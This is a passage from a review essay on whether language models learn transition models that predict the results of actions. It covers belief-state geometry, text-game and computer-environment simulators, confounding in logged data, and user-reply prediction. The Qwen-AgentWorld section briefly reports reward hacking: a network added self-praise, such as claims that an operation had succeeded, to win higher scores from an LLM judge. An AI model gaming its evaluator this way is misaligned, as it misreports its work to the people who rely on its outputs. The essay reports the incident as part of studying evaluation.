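| Look, see light | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toggle, look, see light | 0.26 | 0.2 |
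| Toggle twice, look, see light | 0.692 | 0.8 |
| Look, see light, toggle, look, see light | 0.08 | 0 |

An agent at either box has the same state, 0.8, but should make different predictions about the switch. A probe that recovers 0.8 from a network doesn't show which kind of switch the network has learned about, or whether it has learned about switches at all. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states more generally that even an exact account of the hidden state is enough for prediction and control only if the transition, observation and reward models are also known.

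A few numbers can be enough to steer a network without being a complete state. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a recurrent network trained to predict the motion of two objects. Changing its activations along four directions was enough to change an object's velocity. One step later, between 0.8 and 13.7 per cent of the change still lay along those directions. The rest had moved elsewhere in the network's activity, where much of it continued to affect the predicted motion, so the network needed more than those four directions to carry the change forward.

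A researcher can easily supply the missing functions without noticing. Someone who decodes "the lamp is probably on" knows how switches work, and so concludes that the network can predict what toggling will do. A reader can reword almost any fact as a prediction about actions. "Marseille is on the coast" becomes "if you went to Marseille, you would see the sea", but that prediction comes from the reader. The network can be credited with predicting the effect of toggling only if its own predictions change from 0.8 to 0.26 after it reads that somebody pressed the switch.

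### Belief states

The older way to handle a situation the agent can't fully see is to keep a belief state, with a probability for each of a set of assumed hidden states. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the new belief in hidden state s′ is proportional to

Pr(o | s′, a) × Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s)

For the lamp, the belief state is 0.8 for on and 0.2 for off, the same numbers as the predictions for the two core tests, because looking always shows the lamp's true state. In general, the belief state and the prediction vector differ. A belief state refers to hidden conditions that a modeller has assumed, whereas a prediction vector refers only to what the agent could do and see. The prediction vector fits Sutton's later description of knowledge as statements about an agent's stream of experience that can be checked against that experience.

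State tracking and transition models still overlap when the agent is uncertain of the state, because the update formula contains Pr(s′ | s, a), a transition model without the reward.

The 2001 paper left open how to learn all this from data. Herbert Jaeger had shown how to learn a predictive model of a system without actions. With several actions, the results in the data depend on how somebody chose among them, which breaks an assumption of his method. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) criticized earlier work for trying to learn exact models, an approach they said can't scale to complex systems.

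### Transformers that encode beliefs

Neural networks can learn belief states without being trained to represent them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from hidden Markov processes. One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and each state is most likely to emit a different symbol. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The beliefs an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

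Since a linear probe can't tell beliefs from next-symbol predictions in Mess3, Shai and colleagues also used a process that separates them. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An observer of this process can be in 36 distinct belief states, many with identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between pairs of beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. Because it would matter later, the network kept information that was useless for predicting the next symbol. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

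They did not test whether the networks carry out the belief update or reach the right belief some other way. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question. It interprets attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, as moving information around the space of beliefs to build up the geometric pattern.

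*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that off-the-shelf language models also encode beliefs about such sequences. When the researchers overwrote the encoded belief, the models predicted about as well as before, unless the inserted belief was unrelated to the sequence, in which case they did much worse.

For ordinary text, nobody knows what the hidden states are. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like beliefs and found 13 candidates. In five, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did, but steering the model also worked reasonably well in only one of those five. That group seemed to separate first-, second- and third-person writing, and most of the others concerned grammar or register. If these groups represent beliefs, the beliefs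 are mostly about the kind of text, which is compatible with reading A, that the models contain only mimicry.

These results don't challenge reading B, the claim about the consequences of actions, because hidden Markov models have no actions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines a world model by how it links sequences of actions to outcomes, and notes that for a "contemplative" agent, which senses but never acts, the model reduces to a hidden Markov model. In the 2001 terminology, every test then has the same action, waiting. If the box had a window and no switch, a network could track p perfectly, but there would be no 0.9 − 0.8p to learn.

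### Putting actions into the stream

Poker has both hidden information and actions. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-type network on more than two million simulated hands. A probe with a hidden layer identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98 per cent accuracy, compared with about 80 per cent for a linear probe. Since the cards were in the text, the more powerful probe might have worked out some of the ranks itself rather than reading them from the network. A player's chance of winning is a better test, because it depends on cards the player can't see. The correlation between the probe's estimate of that chance and the simulated value was only 0.59.

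Kamel and colleagues also prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the beliefs, but only for a fixed policy. The weights depend on how the players usually act, so the sum gives the chance of winning if everyone keeps playing as usual. It doesn't predict what would happen if this player raised instead.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two simple random machines so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained small transformers to predict the whole exchange. Each machine's rule has the form of a transition model, giving the probability of an output and a new internal state from an input and the old state. The transformers encoded a separate belief about each machine, which linear probes recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence moved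 the predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those of an ideal observer with that belief. For some processes, this kind of edit did not work well.

The edit changes the state, not the action. Still, the machines behave randomly, so the network will have seen different inputs in similar situations, and it must use the input each machine actually received to predict the replies. This is probably the closest that research on belief geometry has come to finding a transition model, though only in small networks and on artificial data.

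Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, work out how much a predictor of such a stream can know about consequences. Suppose it gives correct probabilities p(a, o | h) for the next action and observation together. Let q(a | h) be the probability it gives to the action alone. Then

p(o | h, a) = p(a, o | h) / q(a | h)

which is the probability of each observation given the action. So a perfect predictor of the joint stream does contain a model of the environment, for every action that the recorded agent might have taken. If q(a | h) is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no prediction at all.

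Baltieri and colleagues give an example that resembles the lamp. The hidden state is 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a reading that is sometimes wrong. An agent can leave the state alone any number of times and keep collecting evidence about it, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the recorded agent always resets after leaving the state alone once or twice, five states are enough to predict the recording as well as possible, and training a network on it would not push the network to learn more. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's behaviour may describe only that agent's interactions with its environment. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes, which predicted normal journeys well and failed after detours, seem to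 be a practical case of this.

Predicting a stream that includes the agent can also require state that has no bearing on the consequences of actions. Kamel and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network trained on chess games represented the players' skill as well as the board. Skill helps predict the next move but doesn't change the move's effect on the board.

Researchers have begun to look for beliefs in language models that take actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model that moves around a grid containing a key and a door. The researchers use separate probes to estimate the model's position, whether it has the key, and the state of the door, and they also ask the model about these directly. Under the 2001 definition of state, "the door is locked" means that pushing the door would fail but would work if the key were used first. The probes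 recover the door's state, but testing whether the model predicts, before it moves, what each of those actions would do requires a separate measurement.

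## Predicting the outcome of an action described in text

Human writing is full of passages in which somebody does something and a result follows. The probability that a network gives to such a passage is the product of two factors:

p(action, outcome | history) = p(action | history) × p(outcome | history, action)

The factor p(action | history) is a policy, and p(outcome | history, action) is a transition model with the history in place of the state. By the chain rule of probability, their product is the probability of the action and outcome together given the history, so the factorization holds for any record that puts actions before their outcomes. Zhu points out that ordinary next-token training on such records can teach a network both factors. Baltieri and colleagues divided the same formula by the policy to extract a model of the environment from a predictor of a whole stream.

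### A command and its printed result

On a command line, a person types an instruction and the computer prints the result. Suppose a folder holds two files, draft.txt and notes.txt. The user types "rm draft.txt", which deletes that file and prints nothing. Then she types "ls", which lists the folder, and the computer prints "notes.txt". A network reading this session might give its parts these probabilities:

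| Text | Who produced it | Probability p | Error, −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm draft.txt | The user | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| ls | The user | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| notes.txt | The computer | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network has little information about which file she will delete, so its error on that command stays high however long it trains. The printed list follows almost entirely from the earlier lines, but the network can predict it correctly only by taking the deletion into account. If she had typed "rm notes.txt", the same "ls" would have printed "draft.txt". Training on many recorded sessions pushes the network towards a function that takes the situation and the command and returns the right list in either case. This function is a transition model by Dyna's definition.

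Sutton told Patel that the next token is "what they should say". This is roughly true of the command "rm draft.txt", though pretraining teaches what people did type, including their mistakes, and only post-training introduces the "should". It is false of "notes.txt", which the computer printed. That line is the environment's response, not an action or something a person would say.

Sutton's remark does fit an agent in use, which writes only the commands. When the network finishes a command, the surrounding software stops it, runs the command and adds the real output to the text. But if the software let the network continue, the same weights would predict the output.

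Other kinds of text support Sutton's view better. A novelist invents both the leap from the roof and the soft landing, so a network that learns the outcome factor from novels learns what happens in stories. Zhu also notes that if a record puts the outcome before the action, next-token training teaches the network to predict the outcome without the action, and then to guess the action from the outcome. An accident report that describes a collapsed bridge before its cause therefore trains a network to diagnose causes much more than to predict what an action will do.

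*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the broader objection that a sequence model learns which tokens are likely and can predict them accurately without learning how the underlying states change, which is what a world model learns. For example, most commands on a command line leave the files unchanged, so a network that always repeated the last file list it had seen would usually be right. Its average error would be low, but it would fail whenever a command changed the list.

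This is a good reason to test cases in which an action changes something, but it doesn't show that networks fail in them. The same paper accepts that language models may approximate a world model in narrow, well-represented domains, though it calls this behaviour fragile.

### A world that contains only text

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are a special case of world models. Formally, a world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Dubois treats all the text so far as the state and adding one token as the only kind of action. The next state is then the old text with that token at the end, so every language model fits the definition.

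The action is adding a token, and the rule returns the correct outcome for every token the network could have added. It would be equally correct if the network's weights were random. Training changes only how the network chooses the next token, and Dubois accepts this, writing that the transition is trivial and "all content is in the policy". Sutton's complaint was that the next token is an action and that nothing predicts the world's response, and both points also hold in the formal argument.

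The rule for adding a token is a transition model in Sutton's sense, since Sutton counts the rules of Go as a model even though no agent had to learn them. But it models a world that contains only text. If that were enough to count as a world model, a word processor would have one too, and the term would no longer distinguish a system that can predict the result of a command from one that can't.

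Dubois also cites nontrivial evidence, such as the board representation that researchers found in Othello-GPT's activations. But the rule for adding a token doesn't use that representation, so the evidence supports the claim that the network encodes a state, which is different from the formal claim.

The argument is stronger if the user's whole command counts as the action and the computer's whole reply as the outcome. The next state then includes the reply, so adding the action to the text is no longer enough to produce it. A network that produces the correct reply therefore has a nontrivial transition model. Dubois comes close to this view in remarking that a language model acts as simulator and agent at once, but still counts every token as an action, whoever produced it.

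The change also weakens Dubois's claim that records of a state, an action and the next state are thousands of times scarcer than raw text. The claim is plausible for robots, but a good deal of raw text already consists of such records for computers.

### GPT-4 as a game engine

The accuracy of the transition factor has to be measured by experiment. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) describes an early system, RAP, that used one language model for both factors. RAP used one prompt to have the model predict the situation that would follow a step of reasoning, and another to have it choose the next step.

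Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, using 31 small text games about everyday science, such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. Each game is a program, so the true result of every action is known. The researchers followed a winning sequence of moves through each game and recorded what every permitted action would do at each point, for a total of 76,369 transitions. This design suits the alternatives test because it holds the situation fixed, varies the action and has a correct answer for each one.

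GPT-4 received the full state, an action and, in most conditions, a description of the game's rules, and had to write out the next state. The researchers tested it on 2,954 of the transitions. When an action changed something, GPT-4 predicted the direct effect correctly at most 77.1 per cent of the time. For changes that then happen without further action, such as a cup filling after someone turns on the tap, it was correct at most 49.7 per cent of the time. When it had to predict both kinds of change together, its best score was 59.9 per cent.

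Without the rules, GPT-4 still predicted 70.8 per cent of the direct effects correctly, but only 24.4 per cent of the changes that happen on their own. Most of its accuracy on the direct effects therefore came from what it had already learned about taps and cups, with a little help from one or two worked examples from another game.

Wang and colleagues estimated, without running the ten steps, that a simulator with 59.9 per cent accuracy would be right less than 1 per cent of the time after ten steps, because 0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006. The estimate assumes that every step changes something and that one error makes the rest worthless, but the general view at the time was similar. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states that one can in principle prompt a pretrained language model for p(s′ | s, a), but that this "rarely works out of the box".

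GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Three examples, or forty thousand sessions

A year and a half later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested newer models in five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), an imitation online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The models read a real session up to some action and had to predict the environment's reply and whether the task was now complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

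The researchers tested seven general-purpose models, each with no examples and with three. They also took small networks that had only been pretrained and trained them to predict the environment's replies in recorded sessions where GPT-4o chose the actions. They used 40,000 sessions for each of the first three environments. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on sessions |
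|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 13.1 | 49.4 | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 9.2 | 44.3 | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 46.1 | 65.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

GPT-5's score in SciWorld nearly quadrupled after it saw three examples. So few examples can't have taught it how science experiments work, so they probably taught it the environment's phrasing. If the true reply is "You open the fridge" and the model writes "The fridge is now open", this measure counts the prediction as wrong even though it describes the correct outcome. The scores without examples therefore understate what the models could predict. The zeros for StableToolBench are even less informative, because its replies are long and open-ended, and two descriptions of the same reply would hardly ever match word for word.

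Further training on sessions made a bigger difference, and a network with 7 billion weights trained this way beat every large general-purpose model in all five environments. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in the three rule-governed environments levelled off at around 20,000 sessions, and that networks with only 1.5 billion weights could learn most of them. Scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld were near-perfect partly because the network received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. It received no such description in TextWorld.

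The trained networks also worked on new layouts and new types of room in ALFWorld, where agents acting in the simulated world succeeded about as often as agents in the real environment. The networks therefore probably did not just memorise rooms. It is less clear how much of this ability came from pretraining. Testing that would require training a network of the same design from random weights on the same sessions.

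This training is ordinary next-token prediction. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses the usual loss, −log p(s′ | s, a), on records of what happened when an agent tried actions in various states. If the agent enters an invalid date on a website, for example, the network learns to predict the error message. Experts seldom make such mistakes, so recordings of their work rarely contain these results. *RLVR-World* (2025) puts the state and the action in a "question" and the next state in a "response", and applies the same scheme to images and robot signals that have been converted into tokens.

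### Qwen-AgentWorld

The largest study of this kind, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. It trained language models to predict the responses of seven kinds of computer environment: external tools, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The models read and write screens as text. Training used more than 10 million recorded sessions. The models were first pretrained further on sessions, then trained on examples in which they reason about the result before giving it, and finally trained with reinforcement learning that rewards predictions close to the truth.

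The team removed phone, browser and desktop turns in which nothing changed, because these would teach the network to copy the previous screen regardless of the action.

The test used 2,170 cases in which strong agents had acted in real environments, so the true response was known. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the true response and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The standard depended on what the network could have known. The contents of a file written earlier in the session had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible. In a separate test, programs checked definite facts about the predictions, and a language model served as a second filter.

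| Model | Dedicated training in predicting responses | Judge's score, out of 100 | Program checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion weights | Yes | 58.7 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | No | 54.7 | 60.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion weights | Yes | 56.4 | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | No | 47.7 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 58.3 | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 57.8 | 70.7% |
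| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 56.0 | 67.6% |

Dedicated training raised the judge's score by about 4 points for the larger network and almost 9 points for the smaller one, but general-purpose models without it did about as well. The larger network led GPT-5.4 by less than half a point on the judge's score, and GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead on the program checks. Zuo and colleagues describe their larger network as second on those checks, but it is fourth in their own results. On the command line, Claude Opus 4.8, also without dedicated training, got the best score from the judge, 59.2 against 57.7 for the trained network.

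The judge gave partial credit on five scales, so a score of 58.7 is not the percentage of predictions that were right. Scores also varied widely between environments. The best result was 68.5 for software engineering and 37.8 for web search. Predicting a page of search results requires knowing what is on the web at that moment, and skill at predicting consequences can't supply that knowledge.

To test whether the training teaches something general, Zuo and colleagues took a network that had general instruction training but no practice at predicting environments, and applied the reinforcement-learning stage to command-line sessions alone. Its command-line score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas it had not practised, from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tool calls. They take this as evidence that the network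 learned how environments respond to actions in general.

Another possible explanation is that the network quickly learned what kind of answer the judge prefers, which would also fit the gains appearing within the first ten steps of training. In the main training, the team had caught a network adding praise for its own output, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully, to get a higher score. They added program checks to the reward partly to stop this. The gains on the judge's scores therefore probably reflect both better predictions and better presentation. Scores on the program checks, which are harder to raise through presentation, also improved with training, by 7 points for the larger network and 9 for the smaller.

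None of these comparisons isolates pretraining, because GPT-5.4, the Claude models and the Qwen models without dedicated training had all been through post-training. Dedicated training barely improves on the ability to predict responses that a strong model gains from pretraining and ordinary post-training. Weaker models gain more from it, and in a narrow environment it can make a small network more accurate than much larger ones. In both cases, reading B, that language models do not predict the consequences of actions, is false for these environments. Given an action, the models predict the outcome correctly far more often than chance would explain, including for sessions that were not in their training data.

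### Describing a burn and predicting one

Sutton could still say that the models only answer as a well-informed person would, as they do about the boiling pot. *Sutton's View* (2025), a blog post about the interview, uses that example to ask whether describing a consequence is the same as understanding it. It also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it.

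A network can describe an outcome correctly even if its way of predicting it is poor. For example, it might have learned only that the words "boiling pot" and "burn" go together. Water in a vacuum chamber boils at room temperature when the pressure falls to about a fortieth of normal. If someone lets the air back in and touches the pot at once, it will feel cool. A network that has learned only this association will predict a burn here too, whereas an accurate transition model will take the pressure into account.

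Computers provide many such cases, because a program's output often differs from what a person would say it prints. Zuo and colleagues describe a session in which the network saw a file's contents and, several turns later, had to predict the output of a command that counts its bytes. The network counted the characters one by one, including the invisible ones that end each line, and correctly predicted 53, whereas a person would probably have guessed a round number.

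Another check is to vary the wording of the question. A transition model's prediction depends on the state and the action, so it should stay the same if the question about the pot is reworded, or if a character in a story touches the pot and no question is asked. Li and colleagues found that three examples had a large effect, which suggests that predictions may not be this stable, but their measure can't distinguish a change in the predicted outcome from a change in its phrasing. A better test would reword the action, keep the situation the same, and compare the predicted outcomes instead of the text.

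Unfamiliar actions are a harder test, and Li and colleagues came closer to measuring their effect. They let agents act inside the trained network's simulated world, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by the rate the agent achieved when it worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the two rates were equal. They trained one network on 4,000 SciWorld sessions, all played by GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted in that simulated world, the ratio was only 0.49, because it took actions that GPT-4o rarely took. When the 4,000 sessions came from four different agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. The network's predictions depended heavily on which agents' actions it had been trained on. A person who understood SciWorld's science experiments could predict the results of mistakes without first seeing every kind, whereas Dyna-Q's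 table holds only the results of actions that have already been tried.

Errors can also build up over a long chain of steps. Zhu warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions over long interactions or for unfamiliar actions. Li and colleagues trained several networks on the full set of sessions. For one of them, the ratio averaged over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, so most plans that worked in the simulated world also worked in the real one. These results are much better than the collapse Wang and colleagues expected after ten steps.

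In WebShop the ratio was only 0.67, but when the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The network had no information about the shop's stock and had been making it up. Once it had the right products, it predicted the results of clicking and buying well, so the earlier errors arose mainly because it lacked information about the state.

In the Qwen study's program checks, the models were much better at predicting that an action would fail than at tracking the effects of actions through a long session. At the command line, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted that a faulty command would produce an error 88.7 per cent of the time. When the right answer depended on a change made earlier in the session, such as a rewritten file, it was right only 53.7 per cent of the time, and the best model was right 56.1 per cent of the time.

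Zuo and colleagues also examined predictions that a model made without being asked, unlike the prompted predictions that Sutton dismissed. They found where the model's written reasoning on command-line tasks forecast the computer's next response, and compared each forecast with the actual response. The model was right 69.9 per cent of the time before it was trained to predict responses and 78.3 per cent afterwards. These figures exclude turns in which it made no forecast, so they don't measure how often it makes one.

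In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would work out where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so the model kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, and it fixed the list of recipients. Even the wrong prediction was about what the server would do with the next message, so the server's reply could contradict it.

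## One's own actions and other people's recorded actions

Sutton wants an agent to learn by acting and seeing what follows, whereas a language model learns mostly from records of what people did. Dyna-Q learns its model with the rule Model(S, A) ← R, S′, which doesn't record who took the action. The agent could therefore watch someone else walk down a corridor and enter each step in its table as if it had taken the step itself.

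### Learning from another agent's records

Off-policy learning is learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. Q-learning is an example, because its update uses the value of the best next action even when the agent takes a different one. Learning a transition model is simpler, because p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on a policy. The policy that produced the data only determines which entries the agent can fill in, and those entries are as accurate as if the agent had taken the actions itself.

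Another agent's records are enough to learn the effects of actions if every action of interest occurs at least sometimes in every state, and if the recorded state includes everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, if a technician restarts servers only on Tuesdays, the records can omit the day as long as it has no effect on the faults.

### The restart that works nine times in ten

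Suppose a company's servers fail in two equally common ways. When one fails, an employee looks at it and decides what to do, but the log records only the action and whether the server recovered.

| Fault | Share of failures | What staff do | Chance that a restart would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hang | 50% | Restart the server | 90% |
| Disk failure | 50% | Replace the disk | 10% |

The log will show that 90 per cent of restarts succeed. An agent that learns from the log and then restarts every failed server will succeed only 50 per cent of the time. Both figures come from the same two success rates, with different weights:

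p(recovers | restart seen) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

p(recovers | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

In Judea Pearl's work on causation, do(restart) means that someone performs a restart regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to one. In the first line, seeing a restart is evidence that the fault was a hang, but in the second line the restart is no evidence about the fault, so both faults keep their original shares. The type of fault is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome.

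Even a perfect predictor of the log would give 0.9, which is correct for the staff's restarts but wrong for the agent's. Similarly, next-token training can teach a network the factor p(outcome | history, action), but the network can use this factor as a transition model for its own actions only if the history contains what the people in the records were responding to.

If the staff had logged what they saw, the agent could separate the two faults, but it would still have no data on restarting a server with a failed disk, because nobody ever did it. If staff restarted one in twenty of those servers anyway, the log of 2,000 failures would contain 1,000 restarts after hangs, of which 900 worked, and 50 after disk failures, of which 5 worked. Pooling all the restarts gives a success rate of 905 out of 1,050, or 86 per cent. Calculating the success rate for each fault separately, then averaging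 the two rates by how common the faults are, gives the right answer, 50 per cent. Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment.

The agent could instead weight each record by the probability that the new policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the staff would. The 50 restarts after disk failures would then count 20 times each, which also gives an estimate of 50 per cent. But the estimate for disk failures would depend on the five restarts that happened to work, and the agent would need new weights for every new policy.

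Recorded computer sessions have a similar gap. People usually type a file name because they know the file exists, perhaps from another window that the record doesn't show. A network trained on these sessions could therefore make up a file name and predict the file's contents, when the computer would really return an error message.

### An agent's own records can mislead it

An agent that acts for itself can still face this problem. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The agent can see which bear it has met, so it mostly hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies.

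Suppose the agent uses this experience to learn a model that predicts the reward from its actions alone and leaves out the bear. The agent's hugs have nearly always earned 1, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. An agent that hugged whatever it met would average only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will go to the forest. It should stay at home, because even looking before hugging earns only 0.5 on average.

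Rezende and colleagues call a model that uses only part of the observations a partial model, and they give MuZero as an example. Partial models are suitable in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, anything the policy uses that the model lacks becomes a confounder. Rezende and colleagues correct for this by giving the model a quantity that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, such as the probabilities the policy gave to each action. Researchers can always record such a quantity because they control the agent's program, but they can't record what a technician was thinking.

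Acting for oneself is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a correct transition model, but it makes it easy to know what influenced the choice of action. A language model that works as an agent has this advantage almost automatically, because the same network chooses the action and predicts the result from the same context. The advantage would weaken if developers deleted part of that context, such as the model's earlier reasoning, before the model learned from the transcript.

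### Experiments that other people ran

Much human writing includes the reasons for an action. An incident report may record that an engineer restarted a process because it had hung, and a medical paper may describe patients whose treatment was chosen by coin toss. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that the data in a scientific paper don't become merely observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

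One study tested how much a network can learn by copying an expert that experiments. Each problem had five variables, A to E, which influenced each other in a hidden pattern that changed from problem to problem. A programmed expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects on the others, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The network learned only to imitate the expert's actions. In its training problems, D never influenced E, even indirectly. When the network then acted on new problems in which D strongly influenced E, it still earned close to the best possible reward.

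The expert's records satisfied the condition about the recorded state. The expert started with a random variable and then took the others in order, so the hidden pattern could not affect which experiment it ran, and it based its later choices on results that the network could also see. Because the pattern was new each time, the network learned a method for finding out the consequences rather than a fixed table of them. The method worked only because the network could intervene for itself during the test.

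Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. In a text game, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The player wasn't told which feature mattered but could alter objects to find out. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered two of the features. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result reflects what Chinchilla could do with a very good prompt.

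This is evidence that predicting human text can teach a model something about intervening in the world. But Lampinen and colleagues say active learning can be substantially more effective than passive learning for people, animals and reinforcement-learning agents. Their test problems were also small, with few possible experiments.

### When the model's own output is the action

A language model is pretrained on text written by many other people. When it is later used, the text it writes is its own action, but its weights still hold what it learned about other people's actions.

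Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolate the resulting error in a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A network learns from records of the expert's games that do not include the prize's location. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the network plays, it also opens each box half the time, but it then predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is one half. The network treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, just as a restart in the server log is evidence of a hang. If the network could see where the prize was, the error would vanish, because its choice would add no information about the location.

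*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has to name the author of a research paper. The model is unsure and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. Because people who write such statements usually know who the author is, the model continues as if its guess were a fact.

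They also describe an error a network can make about its own later actions. Players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because most of them choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. A network that learns from random players and then imitates the winners will usually start with a heart too, although it would always win after starting with a diamond. Its estimate of the chance of winning after a diamond is correct for the random players but too low for its own play.

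A larger network trained on the same data would make the same mistakes, because the mistakes come from predicting that data correctly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the network on its own actions and their results removes the errors in the limit, and they show improvement in small networks on simple games. The retraining works because the network has no access to the hidden fact when it chooses, so in its own records the choice is no longer evidence about that fact. They suggest that this may partly explain why post-training on a model's own output works.

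### Predicting what a person will reply

Sutton said that a language model in a conversation has no prediction about how the person will respond to what it says, and Patel answered that one can ask it for a prediction. Even without being asked, a chatbot that kept generating text past the end of its own message would predict the user's reply, just as an agent that kept generating text past its command would predict the computer's output. The network usually does not compute this prediction, but Dyna-Q's table also contains entries that the agent is not using at the moment. Sutton's claim is too strong if he meant that the network cannot predict the reply at all, but experiments are needed to determine how accurate its predictions are.

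*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 real conversations between 1,058 people and 20 chatbots. The participants also wrote private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. Three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) tried to predict the user's next message. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 on how close it was in meaning to the real message.

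The models averaged 21.6 with only the conversation and 30.6 when they also had the private notes. The notes are like the unrecorded look at the server, because they contain what drove the person's behaviour. The predictions were poor even with the notes, but Jin and colleagues report no human score for comparison, and a user who has just received a travel plan could reasonably ask about almost anything next. The test also falls short of Sutton's question, because the models predict the reply to a message that some chatbot has already sent, and the test does not check whether the prediction changes correctly when that message changes.

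Training a model to be an assistant may make it worse at simulating users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a Microsoft study, found that assistant models play the user badly when prompted to, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. A model trained on the users' side of a large collection of conversations did better. Assistants performed worse when talking to this more realistic user.

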